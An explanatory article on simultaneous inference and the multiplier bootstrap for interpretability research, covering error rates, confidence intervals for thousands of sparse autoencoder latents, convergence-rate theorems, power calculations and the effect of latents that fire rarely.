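# Bootstrap simultaneous inference for neurons, probe directions and features that outnumber the examples

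## What is reported, and what joint error control promises

Simultaneous inference is the branch of statistics that deals with the chance that any of many estimates from one dataset is wrong. The bootstrap estimates such chances by resampling the data. Both are useful to interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks. These researchers often search thousands of parts of a language model for the few associated with some behaviour, and they may have only a few hundred labelled texts, so some parts will seem to be associated with the behaviour by chance.

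### The things searched and the examples

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. A neuron is one position in the list, and a direction is a weighted sum of positions. A linear probe is a direction fitted to labels by linear or logistic regression, for example to predict whether a review is positive from its activations.

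Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers work with sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Each learned unit, called a latent, has a direction that it adds to the sum and an activation that measures how strongly it is present in a given text.

An attribution is an estimate of how much a neuron or latent contributes to a model's output. Ablation measures the contribution directly by setting the latent to zero (or to its average) and recording how the output changes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines the attribution as the first-order approximation of that output change, which is the change in the latent multiplied by the gradient of the output, averaged over prompts. Computing the gradient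 requires only one backward pass per prompt, so attributions for a whole dictionary of latents take little compute.

A candidate is any neuron, latent, direction or component that the search could have reported, and p is the number of candidates. Each example is one independently sampled unit, usually a document or a prompt, and n is the number of examples.

In this field the number of candidates, p, is usually larger than the number of examples, n. The model and the autoencoder fix p, and searching a bigger dictionary takes almost no extra work, while someone has to label each additional example. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for sentiment latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 32,768 latents and 4,096 labelled sentences. The method needed more examples than candidates, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active latents,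 and the results don't cover the other 32,256. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, works with datasets of several hundred answers to open-ended survey questions. Carlson uses an autoencoder to turn each answer into about 10,000 yes-or-no indicators, then compares treated and untreated respondents on every indicator.

### What searching does to an ordinary test

Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 candidates at the 5% level, and none of them is related to the label. On average, about 500 will pass. Correlation between the candidates does not change this average, but it makes the count vary more from one dataset to the next. If the tests are independent, the smallest p-value will be around 0.0001, which would look convincing in a paper that reported only that candidate.

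With m independent tests at level α and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − α)^m, as Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing*. At the 5% level, this is already 40% for ten tests and over 99% for a hundred. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) take the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* from a brain-imaging study in which an analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found regions of a dead fish's brain that predicted human emotions. They add that correction alone will not fix interpretability's problems, because interpretability methods also find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

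Confidence intervals have the same problem. An ordinary 90% interval covers the true value 90% of the time for a quantity chosen in advance. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) simulates an analyst who reports the interval for whichever candidate ranked highest. That interval covered the true value in 89% of datasets with strong signal, 78% with medium signal, and fewer than 1% with no signal, which is the case a reader would most want to detect.

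### Error rates and the claims they allow

Let R be the number of candidates that an author reports and V the number of those that are false. The author knows R but not V. The error rates below all limit V, or V relative to R, but they differ a good deal in what the author may then claim.

The **familywise error rate (FWER)** is the probability that V is at least 1. A limit on the FWER is useful only if it holds however many of the candidates are real. If the limit is 5%, the author can state with 95% confidence that every candidate on the list is a true finding. The 95% describes the procedure over repeated datasets, including those in which it reports nothing. Hemerik points out that if no candidate is real, any list the procedure produces is wrong, and the 5% only limits how often it produces one.

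The **k-FWER** is the probability that V is at least k, so k = 1 gives the FWER. An author who sets k = 5 can state with 95% confidence that at most four of the reported candidates are false. That limit is useful for a list of forty candidates but not very useful for a list of six. It is meaningless for a list of four or fewer, because any list that short satisfies it. *Control of generalized error rates in multiple testing* (2007) supplies bootstrap procedures for controlling this rate, and Carlson proves that they remain valid when candidates far outnumber examples.

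**False discovery rate (FDR).** The FDR is the expected value of V/R, where V/R is counted as zero when R is zero. Controlling it limits only the average of V/R over repeated datasets. Enkhbayar reports 129 latents at an FDR of 10% and suggests that researchers may say that at most 10% of the 129 are false positives. FDR control doesn't support that claim, because the share in this list could be 20% if lower shares in other datasets keep the average within 10%. A claim about this one list requires a limit on the probability that V/R exceeds 10%, which statisticians call control of the false discovery exceedance.

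A second limitation is that the usual definition of FDR control covers one set of rejections but not the subsets a researcher might pick from it, as Goeman, de Heide and Solari (2025) point out in *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control*. At a 10% rate, about 13 of 129 latents could be false. If the researcher then writes up only the ten that are easiest to describe, the guarantee does not rule out that all ten are false.

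**Simultaneous intervals.** Here every candidate j, reported or not, gets an interval C_j for its true value θ_j, and the intervals satisfy

$$P(\theta_j \in C_j \ \text{for all}\ j = 1,\dots,p) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

These simultaneous intervals include FWER control as a special case. If an author reports only the candidates whose intervals exclude zero, a false report requires an interval that misses a true value of zero, and the probability that any interval misses its true value is at most α. The intervals also show how large each effect could be and, unlike a list of rejections, support negative claims about unreported candidates, for example that no other latent differs between the two classes by more than a stated amount.

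### Why joint coverage survives a search

If all p intervals cover their true values, then the intervals in any subset cover theirs too, whatever led someone to pick that subset. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Data Bootstrap*, write this as a single line. For a candidate ĵ chosen after looking at the data,

$$P(\theta_{\hat\jmath} \in C_{\hat\jmath}) \ \ge\ P(\theta_j \in C_j \ \text{for all}\ j) \ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

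The argument does not depend on the rule that picks ĵ. The researcher can choose the largest effect or the latent with the most appealing description, and need not be able to state the rule. The choice can even use other data, as *Post-Selection Inference for Network Structure* (2026) notes, provided ĵ is on the list.

Conversely, intervals that remain valid under every possible selection rule must be simultaneous. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) proves this with a rule that always selects an interval that misses its target, if there is one. Under that rule, the selected interval covers its target only when all the intervals cover theirs.

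The guarantee then depends on which hypotheses are on the list. In *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, Goeman and Solari (2022) call this list the universe, which they define as all the hypotheses the analyst could have selected had the data been different. If a researcher turned to layer 12 because layer 8 showed nothing, the universe includes both layers. If the researcher would have tried the maximum activation over tokens had the mean failed, the universe includes two hypotheses for every latent, one for the mean and one for the maximum.

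Correcting for twenty candidates is not enough if they were chosen as the best of a larger set. Under the Bonferroni correction (explained below), a family of twenty needs an estimate at least about 3.02 standard errors from zero. Among 10,000 candidates with no effect, about 25 will be that far from zero by chance, so the best twenty would usually all pass.

Statisticians disagree about whether simultaneous coverage is enough. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one real candidate among many null ones and gave all of them simultaneous 90% intervals. The top candidate's interval covered its true value in 98% of all datasets, but in only 81% of those where the top candidate was null. They conclude that an analyst who selects the wrong candidate also gets a misleading interval for it, and they prefer coverage that holds conditional on which candidate was selected. Goeman and Solari reply that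 conditioning discards information, that for any conditional procedure there is an unconditional one that rejects at least as much, and that hardly anyone complains that the FWER is too lenient.

The joint guarantee seems right for a published list of latents, since the reader wants to know about the whole list. The 81% matters more when somebody will build on a single selected latent. The simplest remedy in that case is to select on some of the examples and compute the interval on the rest. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) describes this approach as free of assumptions but wasteful of samples, which is a drawback when there are only 300 examples.

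### Bonferroni and the bootstrap

The simplest way to get simultaneous intervals is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of the p intervals an error probability of α/p instead of α. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that at least one interval misses is at most p × α/p = α. This bound holds however the candidates are related to each other.

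Joint error control widens each interval by raising the critical value, the number of standard errors by which the interval extends on either side of its estimate. At the 5% level, the critical value is 1.96 for one approximately normal estimate and about 4.56 for 10,000 candidates. This makes the intervals 2.3 times as wide, and restoring the old width would take more than five times as many examples. The critical value rises slowly after that, to only about 5.03 for 100,000 candidates.

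Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when candidates are correlated. If all 10,000 were copies of one another, there would be only one test, and a threshold of 1.96 would be enough. An analyst who still used 4.56 would make a false report in about one in 200,000 datasets instead of the intended one in 20. Latents and neurons are far from perfect copies, but many of them overlap, and the analyst seldom knows by how much.

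The bootstrap uses the data to estimate how much wider the intervals must be to account for the search over candidates. It draws n examples at random from the n available, with replacement, and recomputes every effect. The recomputed effects vary around the original ones roughly as the original ones vary around the truth. Each drawn example keeps its activations for all 10,000 candidates, so the resample preserves the correlation between candidates. For each candidate, the gap between the recomputed and original effects is measured in standard errors, and only the largest gap, called the max statistic, is recorded. After a thousand resamples, the value that the max statistic stays below in 95% of them becomes the critical value for every interval. For estimates that are close to normal, this value should fall between 1.96 and 4.56, and closer to 1.96 the more correlated the candidates are.

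The bootstrap can calibrate 10,000 intervals from 300 examples. It never has to invert a 10,000-by-10,000 covariance matrix, the kind of step that forced Enkhbayar down to 512 latents. Chernozhukov and colleagues review the theory, in which the approximation error depends on the number of candidates, p, only through its logarithm. Going from 10,000 candidates to 100,000 raises the natural logarithm from 9.2 to 11.5. The theory puts no restriction on correlations, so exact duplicates don't invalidate it. However, the bootstrap's joint coverage only approaches 95% as the number of examples grows, whereas Bonferroni's guarantee is exact whenever the individual intervals are.

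### Three quantities that a report may concern

So far "effect" has stood for whatever the researcher estimates. In practice it is one of three things.

A per-candidate effect is an association computed for each candidate alone, such as the difference in a latent's mean activation between two classes of text. A joint coefficient is a candidate's weight in one linear probe that includes all the candidates. An average attribution or ablation effect is the change in the model's output from editing the candidate, averaged over prompts.

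An invented example shows how a latent's per-candidate effect, its probe weight and the effect of ablating it can differ. Latents A and B fire on the same texts with the same strength, but they add different directions to the activations. Both have a mean activation of 0.9 on toxic texts and 0.1 on the rest, so each has a per-candidate effect of 0.8. Suppose that the best probe needs a total weight of 2 on the pair. Weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 5 and −3 all give identical predictions on every text, so no amount of data can determine which to use. The later layers of the model respond only to A's direction, so ablating A changes the output but ablating B does not.

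| Quantity | Question it answers | Latents A and B | What its intervals need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-candidate effect | Does this candidate, taken alone, differ between the classes? | 0.8 for both | Independent examples; activations without too many extreme values; no sparsity |
| Joint coefficient | Does it help to predict the label once all the others are in the probe? | Only the sum of the two weights is determined | The same, and also few non-zero coefficients and no near-duplicate candidates |
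| Average attribution or ablation effect | Does the output change when someone edits it? | Non-zero for A, zero for B | A stated edit and output; independent prompts from the population in question; contributions without too many extreme values; no sparsity |

It is correct to report B for its per-candidate effect, and a simultaneous interval around 0.8 would also be correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model uses B. Real latents can show a similar mismatch between their rank and the effect of zeroing them. In an example that Guo and colleagues chose after their main analysis, zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of the answer "Turkish", while zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

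The middle row requires sparsity because the probe has more weights than examples. With 10,000 weights and 300 examples, infinitely many settings of the weights generally fit the labels perfectly, even without exact duplicates. To single one out, the analyst has to make an assumption about the true weights, usually that nearly all of them are zero. A per-candidate effect doesn't need this assumption, because it is a comparison of averages whose value doesn't depend on the other 9,999 candidates.

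## Computing simultaneous intervals for one effect per candidate

A laptop can compute simultaneous intervals for 10,000 per-candidate effects in seconds. The usual method is the multiplier bootstrap. The ordinary bootstrap draws n examples with replacement, which gives each example a random count. That count minus one has mean 0 and variance very close to 1. The multiplier bootstrap instead draws a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 for each example.

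### The algorithm

Suppose that n₁ of the n texts are positive (toxic, say) and the other n₀ are not. Let X_ij be the activation of latent j on text i, averaged over the text's tokens. The estimated effect for latent j is the mean of X_ij over the positive texts minus its mean over the others. This equals an average over all n texts in which each positive text contributes (n/n₁)X_ij and each other text contributes −(n/n₀)X_ij. The bootstrap uses centred contributions, computed by first subtracting from X_ij the mean for latent j in the text's own class.

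1. For every text and every latent, compute the centred contribution

$$\psi_{ij} = \frac{n}{n_1}\,(X_{ij}-\bar X_{1j}) \ \text{ for positive texts}, \qquad \psi_{ij} = -\frac{n}{n_0}\,(X_{ij}-\bar X_{0j}) \ \text{ for the others.}$$

2. Compute each latent's standard error, $s_j = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \psi_{ij}^2}$. Drop latents that never vary, since their standard error is zero.
3. Draw one random number e_i per text from the standard normal distribution. Use the same e_i for all latents.
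4. For each latent compute $T^*_j = \frac{1}{n s_j}\sum_i e_i\psi_{ij}$, and record the largest absolute value over all latents.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a thousand times or more. The critical value c is the number that 95% of the recorded maxima stay below.
6. Give every latent the interval $\hat\theta_j \pm c\,s_j$, where $\hat\theta_j$ is its estimated effect.

Statisticians call the division by s_j in step 4 studentising. Without it, the few latents with the largest activations would produce nearly all the maxima, and every other latent would get an interval as wide as theirs.

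With 500 texts, 10,000 latents and 1,000 draws, the bootstrap needs about five billion multiplications. The critical value is simulated, so it has some error. If the latents are independent, 1,000 draws determine it to within about 0.03, and 10,000 draws to within about 0.01. Running the language model takes much longer than the bootstrap, but Carlson estimates that analyzing several survey and experimental datasets still takes only about an hour on one rented GPU.

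Other per-candidate effects need only a different formula in step 1. For the correlation r_j between a latent and a numerical score, text i contributes $u_i v_{ij} - r_j(u_i^2+v_{ij}^2)/2$, where u and v are the standardised score and activation. A correlation is only approximately an average of such terms. In their review, Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the approximation is good enough if √n times its largest error over all candidates is small compared with 1/√(log p), which is 0.33 for 10,000 candidates.

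### One draw by hand

Suppose we have three latents, A, B and C, and six texts, of which the first three are positive. The factors n/n₁ and n/n₀ are then both 2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations on texts 1, 2, 3 (positive) | 5, 4, 3 | 8, 4, 3 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Activations on texts 4, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 0 |
| Estimated effect | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Centred contributions, texts 1 to 6 | 2, 0, −2, 2, 0, −2 | 6, −2, −4, 2, 0, −2 | 0, 2, −2, 0, −2, 2 |
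| Standard error | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

For latent A, the squared contributions add up to 16, so the standard error is √16/6 = 0.67. Now suppose that the six random numbers are 1.2, −0.5, −0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and −1.1. Multiplying A's contributions by them gives

2(1.2) + 0 − 2(−0.9) + 2(0.4) + 0 − 2(−1.1) = 7.2.

Dividing by six gives a shift of 1.20 in the estimated effect, or 1.80 standard errors. The same six numbers shift B by 2.47 (1.85 standard errors) and C by −0.33 (−0.50 standard errors). The largest absolute shift in standard errors is 1.85, so the algorithm records that value for this draw and moves on to the next.

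The critical value for these three latents comes out somewhere between 2.24 and 2.39. At 2.3, the intervals would be 3 ± 1.5 for A, 4 ± 3.1 for B and 1 ± 1.5 for C, and only C's would include zero. (Six texts are far too few for any of this to be reliable. The example is only there for the arithmetic.)

### Why all the candidates share one multiplier per text

A and B moved almost together in that draw, by 1.80 and 1.85 standard errors, and this was no accident. Text 1 has a large positive contribution to both latents, so a large e₁ pushes both up. Over many draws, the correlation between the shifts of latents j and k is

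$$\frac{\sum_i \psi_{ij}\psi_{ik}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \psi_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \psi_{ik}^2}},$$

because the cross terms, which pair the multiplier of one text with the multiplier of another, average to zero. This is the sample correlation between the two latents' contributions. For A and B it is 28/32 = 0.875, and for C with either of them it is 0.

If each latent had its own multipliers, these correlations would vanish. The bootstrap would then treat A and B as independent and return 2.39, the critical value for three independent estimates. If A and B were exact copies, the right value would be 2.24, the value for two. With 10,000 latents, separate multipliers would reproduce the Bonferroni answer of about 4.56 with much more computation.

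If the shared multipliers are normal, the vector of 10,000 shifts has, given the data, exactly a normal distribution with the sample correlations.

### The theorem behind it

When the number of candidates p is fixed, the central limit theorem justifies all this, because the vector of standardised errors approaches a normal vector as n grows. When p grows with n, the vector has no fixed limiting distribution, and even its maximum keeps growing, roughly like √(2 log p).

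Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2012), in *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums*, got round this by giving up on a limit. They compare the maximum of the p averages with the maximum of p normal variables that have the same variances and correlations, at the same n and the same p, and bound the difference between the two distributions. Let T be the largest of the p scaled averages and c(1 − α) the bootstrap critical value. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, that the variances of the contributions lie between two fixed positive numbers, and that a number B limits their tails. (B can be a bound on the absolute value of every contribution, although slightly weaker exponential conditions will also do.) If B²(log(pn))⁷/n shrinks like some power of 1/n, then

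$$\big|\,P\big(T \le c(1-\alpha)\big) - (1-\alpha)\,\big| \ \le\ C\,n^{-\kappa}$$

for some positive constants C and κ. Two-sided intervals follow by entering each candidate twice, once with its sign reversed, and the later review by Chernozhukov and colleagues extends the result to studentised averages.

The proof, which has four parts, shows why the number of candidates matters only through its logarithm.

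A maximum has a kink wherever two candidates tie, so calculus does not apply to it directly. The proof replaces it with a smooth function,

$$F_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{j=1}^p e^{\beta z_j},$$

which exceeds the true maximum by at most (log p)/β. With 10,000 candidates and β = 100, the gap is at most 0.09.

Next, the proof gradually replaces the real contributions with normal ones that have the same means and covariances. In a Taylor expansion of the smooth maximum, the first-order and second-order terms agree, so any difference comes from the third-order terms. The smooth maximum has p³ third derivatives, or a trillion for 10,000 candidates, but their absolute values sum to at most 6β² for any p, because only candidates near the top influence a maximum.

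The third part converts small errors in the maximum into small errors in probability. It relies on Nazarov's inequality, which limits how much the normal maximum can concentrate near one value, so a tiny shift in the threshold can't change the coverage much. For variables with variance 1, the chance that the maximum falls in a given interval of width δ is at most δ(√(2 log p) + 2). This bound is 6.3% for a width of 0.01 and 10,000 candidates.

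Finally, the bootstrap uses the sample covariances because the true ones are unknown. The proof requires only that the largest error in any entry of the covariance matrix be small. Estimating the whole matrix well would be much harder, and hopeless when p exceeds n.

Per-candidate intervals do not require sparse effects. The assumptions do not restrict the effects, and the contributions are centred, so the errors behave the same way whether 5 of the 10,000 latents differ between the classes or all of them do.

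### Sharper rates since 2012

The original bound on the error shrinks very slowly, at a rate of n^(−1/8) up to logarithmic factors. Statisticians have since improved it, but for a long time they disagreed about how much improvement was possible.

*Central Limit Theorems and Bootstrap in High Dimensions* (2014) extended the theorem from maxima to all rectangles (the sets that restrict each coordinate to an interval) with a rate of n^(−1/6), and suggested that this was nearly the best possible. Koike (2019), in *Notes on the dimension dependence in high-dimensional central limit theorems for hyperrectangles*, weakened the requirement from (log p)⁷/n → 0 to (log p)⁵/n → 0. In the same year, Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Central Limit Theorem and bootstrap approximations in high dimensions*, reached n^(−1/4), both for normal multipliers and for ordinary resampling.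 Their result is the source of the condition that users of the method most often meet,

$$\frac{B^2\,(\log(pn))^5}{n} \to 0 .$$

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Koike (2020), in *Nearly optimal central limit theorem and bootstrap approximations in high dimensions*, then obtained a rate close to n^(−1/2), the rate for a single average, by assuming that the covariance matrix is non-degenerate, meaning that no candidate or combination of candidates is nearly determined by the rest. Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Optimal central limit theorem for bounded random variables in high dimensions*, removed a remaining factor of log n for bounded data. Neither result is much use for latents that come in near-duplicates. Without the non-degeneracy assumption, n^(−1/4) was conjectured to be close to the best possible rate.

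In August 2026, *Cubic-Root Gaussian Approximation under Unrestricted Covariance* (2026) disproved that conjecture by proving a rate of n^(−1/3). In November, two groups independently proved rates close to n^(−1/2) for any covariance matrix, even a singular one. Their papers are *Sharp High-Dimensional Gaussian Approximations over Rectangles without Covariance Restrictions* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2026) and *High-Dimensional Gaussian and Bootstrap Approximation* (Lopes and Masini, 2026). Lopes and Masini also bound the error of the multiplier bootstrap itself, but with higher powers of the logarithm.

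### What the rates certify at 500 examples

Unfortunately, they provide no guarantee. Suppose n = 500, p = 10,000 and B = 1, the smallest bound that a variable with variance 1 can have. A binary latent that is on in half the texts of each class attains this bound, but latents that fire rarely have a much larger B. With these values, log(pn) = 15.42, its fifth power is about 873,000, and dividing by 500 gives about 1,750. The theorem requires this ratio to be near zero. Even reducing it to 1 would take about ten million examples.

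The next table shows each bound at these values. The theorems don't specify their constants, so the last column sets each constant to 1. Each bound limits the difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information.

| Year | Source | Correlations allowed | Bound, apart from its constant | n = 500, p = 10,000, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Chernozhukov and colleagues | any | $(B^2\log^7(pn)/n)^{1/8}$ | 5.0 |
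| 2014 | *Central Limit Theorems and Bootstrap in High Dimensions* | any | $(B^2\log^7(pn)/n)^{1/6}$ | 8.6 |
| 2019 | Koike | any | $(B^2\log^5(pn)/n)^{1/6}$ | 3.5 |
| 2019 | Chernozhukov and colleagues | any | $(B^2\log^5(pn)/n)^{1/4}$ | 6.5 |
| 2020 | Chernozhukov and colleagues | non-degenerate | $B(\log p)^{3/2}\log n/\sqrt n$ | 7.8 |
| 2026 | Aronow and Lopatto | non-degenerate | $B(\log ep)^{3/2}/\sqrt n$ | 1.5 |
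| 2026 | Chernozhukov and colleagues | any | $B\,g\,L\sqrt{D/n}$ | 3.2 |
| 2026 | Lopes and Masini | any | $B\log^3(pn)\log n/\sqrt n$ | 1,020 |

In the seventh row, L = log(ep) = 10.2, D = 1 + log(√n/(B√L)) = 2.9, and g is the expected maximum absolute value of the corresponding normal variables. For 10,000 independent candidates, g is about 4.0. If all the candidates were copies of one another, g would be 0.8 and the bound would fall to 0.6, the only value below 1 that any of these theorems gives here. Even an error of up to 0.6 is too large to support a 95% guarantee, and the real constant may well exceed 1.

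Some of the newer bounds are larger than the older ones because a faster rate raises the ratio inside the brackets to a higher power, which gives a bigger number when the ratio is above 1. The improvement appears at larger n. With constants of 1 and independent candidates, the 2019 bound of n^(−1/4) type falls to 0.05 at about 15 trillion examples, and the 2026 bound in the seventh row does so at about 5 million. Neither bound helps someone with 500 labelled texts.

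A better proof is unlikely to improve the guarantee much for small samples, because Chernozhukov and colleagues construct distributions whose error is at least of order BgL/√n. This matches their upper bound except for the factor √D. A much stronger guarantee at n = 500 would require assumptions about the data beyond a bound on its size.

Replacing the true covariances with sample covariances raises the same problem. Ten thousand latents form about 50 million pairs. With 500 texts, the largest error among the sample correlations of unrelated pairs is about 0.25, but the condition in the 2022 review requires an error well below 1/(log p)², which is 0.012 for p = 10,000.

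Heavy tails make the problem worse, and studentising only partly fixes it. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for high dimensional Central Limit Theorem* (2025) finds that if the contributions have only m finite moments, p can grow no faster than about n^(m/2−1) for ordinary averages, so four moments allow about as many candidates as examples. For studentised averages with bounded third moments, Su and Zhao (2026), in *Sharp High-Dimensional Self-Normalized Central Limit Theorems*, prove that p must grow more slowly than √n if the correlations are arbitrary. If every correlation stays a fixed distance below 1, it is enough that log p grows more slowly than n^(1/3). In their counterexample, rare large values each raise the statistic of a different candidate in a highly correlated block, whereas under the normal approximation the whole block moves together. Near-duplicate candidates with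 heavy tails are therefore the main concern.

### How accurate the intervals are in practice

All these conditions are sufficient to guarantee accuracy even for the worst distribution in a large class, and a method can work well when they don't hold. Simulations are more informative at this size. In 2019, Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated datasets with 400 examples and 400 or 800 candidates, testing at the 10% level. Most methods had false alarm rates close to 10%, and the main exceptions involved skewed data. For one moderately skewed gamma distribution with 400 candidates, normal multipliers gave false alarms in 13 to 15% of datasets, as did Rademacher multipliers, which are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Ordinary resampling gave false alarms in 9 to 10%, as did multipliers with a third moment of 1, which reproduce the skewness of the data.

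The ranking changed when the data were symmetric. With 100 examples, 800 candidates and a heavier-tailed distribution, Rademacher multipliers gave error rates of 10 to 11%. The other methods gave 5 to 7%, which is conservative and makes the intervals wider than necessary. The 2019 paper also proves a faster rate for Rademacher multipliers when the data are symmetric, with (log(pn))³ in place of (log(pn))⁵ and a square root in place of the fourth root.

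Activations are usually skewed to the right, but in a comparison between classes, positive texts contribute with a plus sign and the others with a minus sign. If the classes are equally large and a latent has the same distribution in both, the skewness cancels exactly, and Rademacher multipliers are a natural choice. With 50 toxic texts and 450 others, each toxic text has nine times the weight of a non-toxic text, so the skewness of the toxic class dominates. Ordinary resampling within each class then seems safer, with the standard errors recomputed in every resample.

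The simulations used averages that were not studentised, and studentising adds another error. The algorithm treats the 10,000 standard errors as known, although they are estimated from the same 500 texts. A latent whose standard error happens to be too small is more likely to produce the maximum. For normally distributed activations, independent latents and balanced classes, the t distribution gives a false-alarm rate between 6 and 7% instead of 5%. Bonferroni intervals that use the normal critical value of 4.56 have the same problem.

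Raising the critical value by 0.06, to about 4.62, fixes it and makes the intervals 1.3% wider. A small fixed addition of this kind also has some theoretical support, since the 2019 paper proves that it makes any excess of false alarms disappear faster. The adjustment is worth making when computing joint intervals from a few hundred examples.

There is less evidence for 10,000 candidates than for 800. The logarithm of p rises only from 6.7 to 9.2, so a sudden collapse in coverage would be surprising. But the critical value moves further into the tails, where the normal approximation for each latent is least accurate.

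### Step-down testing

The intervals guard against an error on any of the 10,000 candidates, including those that obviously have an effect. A researcher who only wants a list of non-zero effects can do slightly better with the step-down method of Romano and Wolf, which Chernozhukov and colleagues combined with the multiplier bootstrap in 2012.

The first round, as before, computes the critical value for all candidates and reports those whose estimates are more than that many standard errors from zero. Each later round removes the candidates already reported, recomputes the critical value from the maxima over the remaining ones, and reports any that now pass. The procedure stops when a round adds nothing. Later rounds can reuse the stored draws, so they take almost no extra computation.

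Testing repeatedly does not raise the familywise error rate. Before the round with its first false report, the procedure has removed only candidates with real effects, so all the candidates with no effect are still on the list. A maximum over a longer list is never smaller than a maximum over part of it, so the critical value in that round is at least as high as the one for the no-effect candidates alone. A false report therefore requires some no-effect candidate to exceed the critical value for that group, which happens with probability about 5%.

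The gain from step-down depends on the share of candidates removed in the first round. With 20 independent candidates, removing 10 lowers the critical value from 3.02 to 2.81. With 10,000, removing 100 lowers it by 0.002, and removing 5,000 lowers it from 4.56 to 4.42. Researchers who search a whole dictionary usually report a small fraction of its latents, so step-down will seldom add more than one or two. It takes almost no extra computation, but the lower critical value is valid only for the tests, and intervals for all the candidates still need the first-round value.

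### How large an effect 500 examples can detect

Suppose each class has 250 texts and a latent's activation has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The standard error of the difference in means is √(1/250 + 1/250) = 0.089. An ordinary 95% interval for one latent chosen in advance extends 1.96 × 0.089 = 0.18 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. For 10,000 independent latents, the simultaneous interval extends 4.56 × 0.089 = 0.41.

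This greatly reduces power. The chance that a latent's interval excludes zero is close to Φ(δ/0.089 − c), where δ is the true effect in standard deviations, c is the critical value and Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| True effect, in standard deviations | One latent chosen in advance | Same latent among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 99% | 46% |
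| 0.5 | more than 99% | 85% |

If 100 latents each had a true effect of 0.3, the search would find about 11 of them. An effect has to be about 0.48 to have an 80% chance of being found, compared with 0.25 for a latent chosen in advance. For a latent with an estimate near zero, the interval rules out only effects above about 0.41.

An imbalance between the classes widens the intervals further. With 50 positive texts and 450 others, the half-width is 0.68, although the total is still 500.

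The bootstrap improves much on the balanced half-width of 0.41 only when the latents overlap heavily. If the 10,000 latents came in 5,000 pairs of near-copies, the critical value would be 4.41 and the half-width 0.39. If they came in 500 groups of 20 near-copies, the critical value would be 3.88 and the half-width 0.35. Bonferroni would need 38% more labelled texts to match that half-width.

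## Rare firing, extreme values and dependent tokens

The number of examples that the bootstrap theorems require grows with B², where B is the bound on each example's contribution. B is smallest, at 1, for a latent that fires in half of all documents, but most latents fire far less often.

### Rare firing shrinks the sample

Let X be 1 for documents in which a latent fires and 0 for the others, and let q be its firing rate. Studentising subtracts the mean, q, and divides by the standard deviation, √(q(1 − q)). In a document where the latent fires, this gives

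$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt q},$$

so B is of order 1/√q. Carlson replaces the strict bound with milder conditions on the tails and the fourth moment, but these lead to the same order. The fourth moment of a studentised indicator is about 1/q, and it has to stay below a constant times B².

| Share of documents in which the latent fires | B | Expected firings in 500 documents |
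|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 250 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 50 |
| 2% | 7.0 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 5 |
| 0.2% | 22.3 | 1 |

Since B² is about 1/q, the rate condition on B²/n becomes a condition on 1/(nq), where nq is the expected number of documents in which the latent fires. For a latent that fires in 2% of documents, 500 documents give an effective sample size of about ten. Real activations also vary in strength when the latent fires, which raises B further.

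### How often latents fire

Most published firing rates are per token. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the *Gemma Scope 2* autoencoders on Google's Gemma 3 models. Each autoencoder has between about 16,000 and a million latents, with a target of 10 to 150 active latents per token. Dividing the target by the number of latents gives mean firing rates between 0.001% and 0.9% of tokens.

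The rate per document is higher than the rate per token, because a latent can fire on any of the document's tokens, but it can still be very low. With 262,144 latents and 10 active per token, a document of 200 tokens can activate at most 2,000 of them. The average latent therefore fires in fewer than 1% of such documents, or at most four out of 500. The typical latent probably fires even less often, because a few frequent latents pull up the mean. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports such a long-tailed distribution, with a mean rate of 0.8% of tokens (32 of 4,096 latents).

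Carlson's data give a count at the level of whole texts. In 758 survey answers, only 5,420 of roughly 10,000 indicators varied at all.

### Dead and dense latents

Researchers call a latent dead if it never fires on any input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the share of dead latents ranged from under 5% to over 95%, depending on the model. They attribute most dead latents to activation dimensions whose mean is large compared with their variation from token to token. Such a dimension adds nearly the same amount to a latent's input every time, so before training, latents that point against it can never fire and latents that point along it fire on every input. Subtracting the mean activation before training removes this cause.

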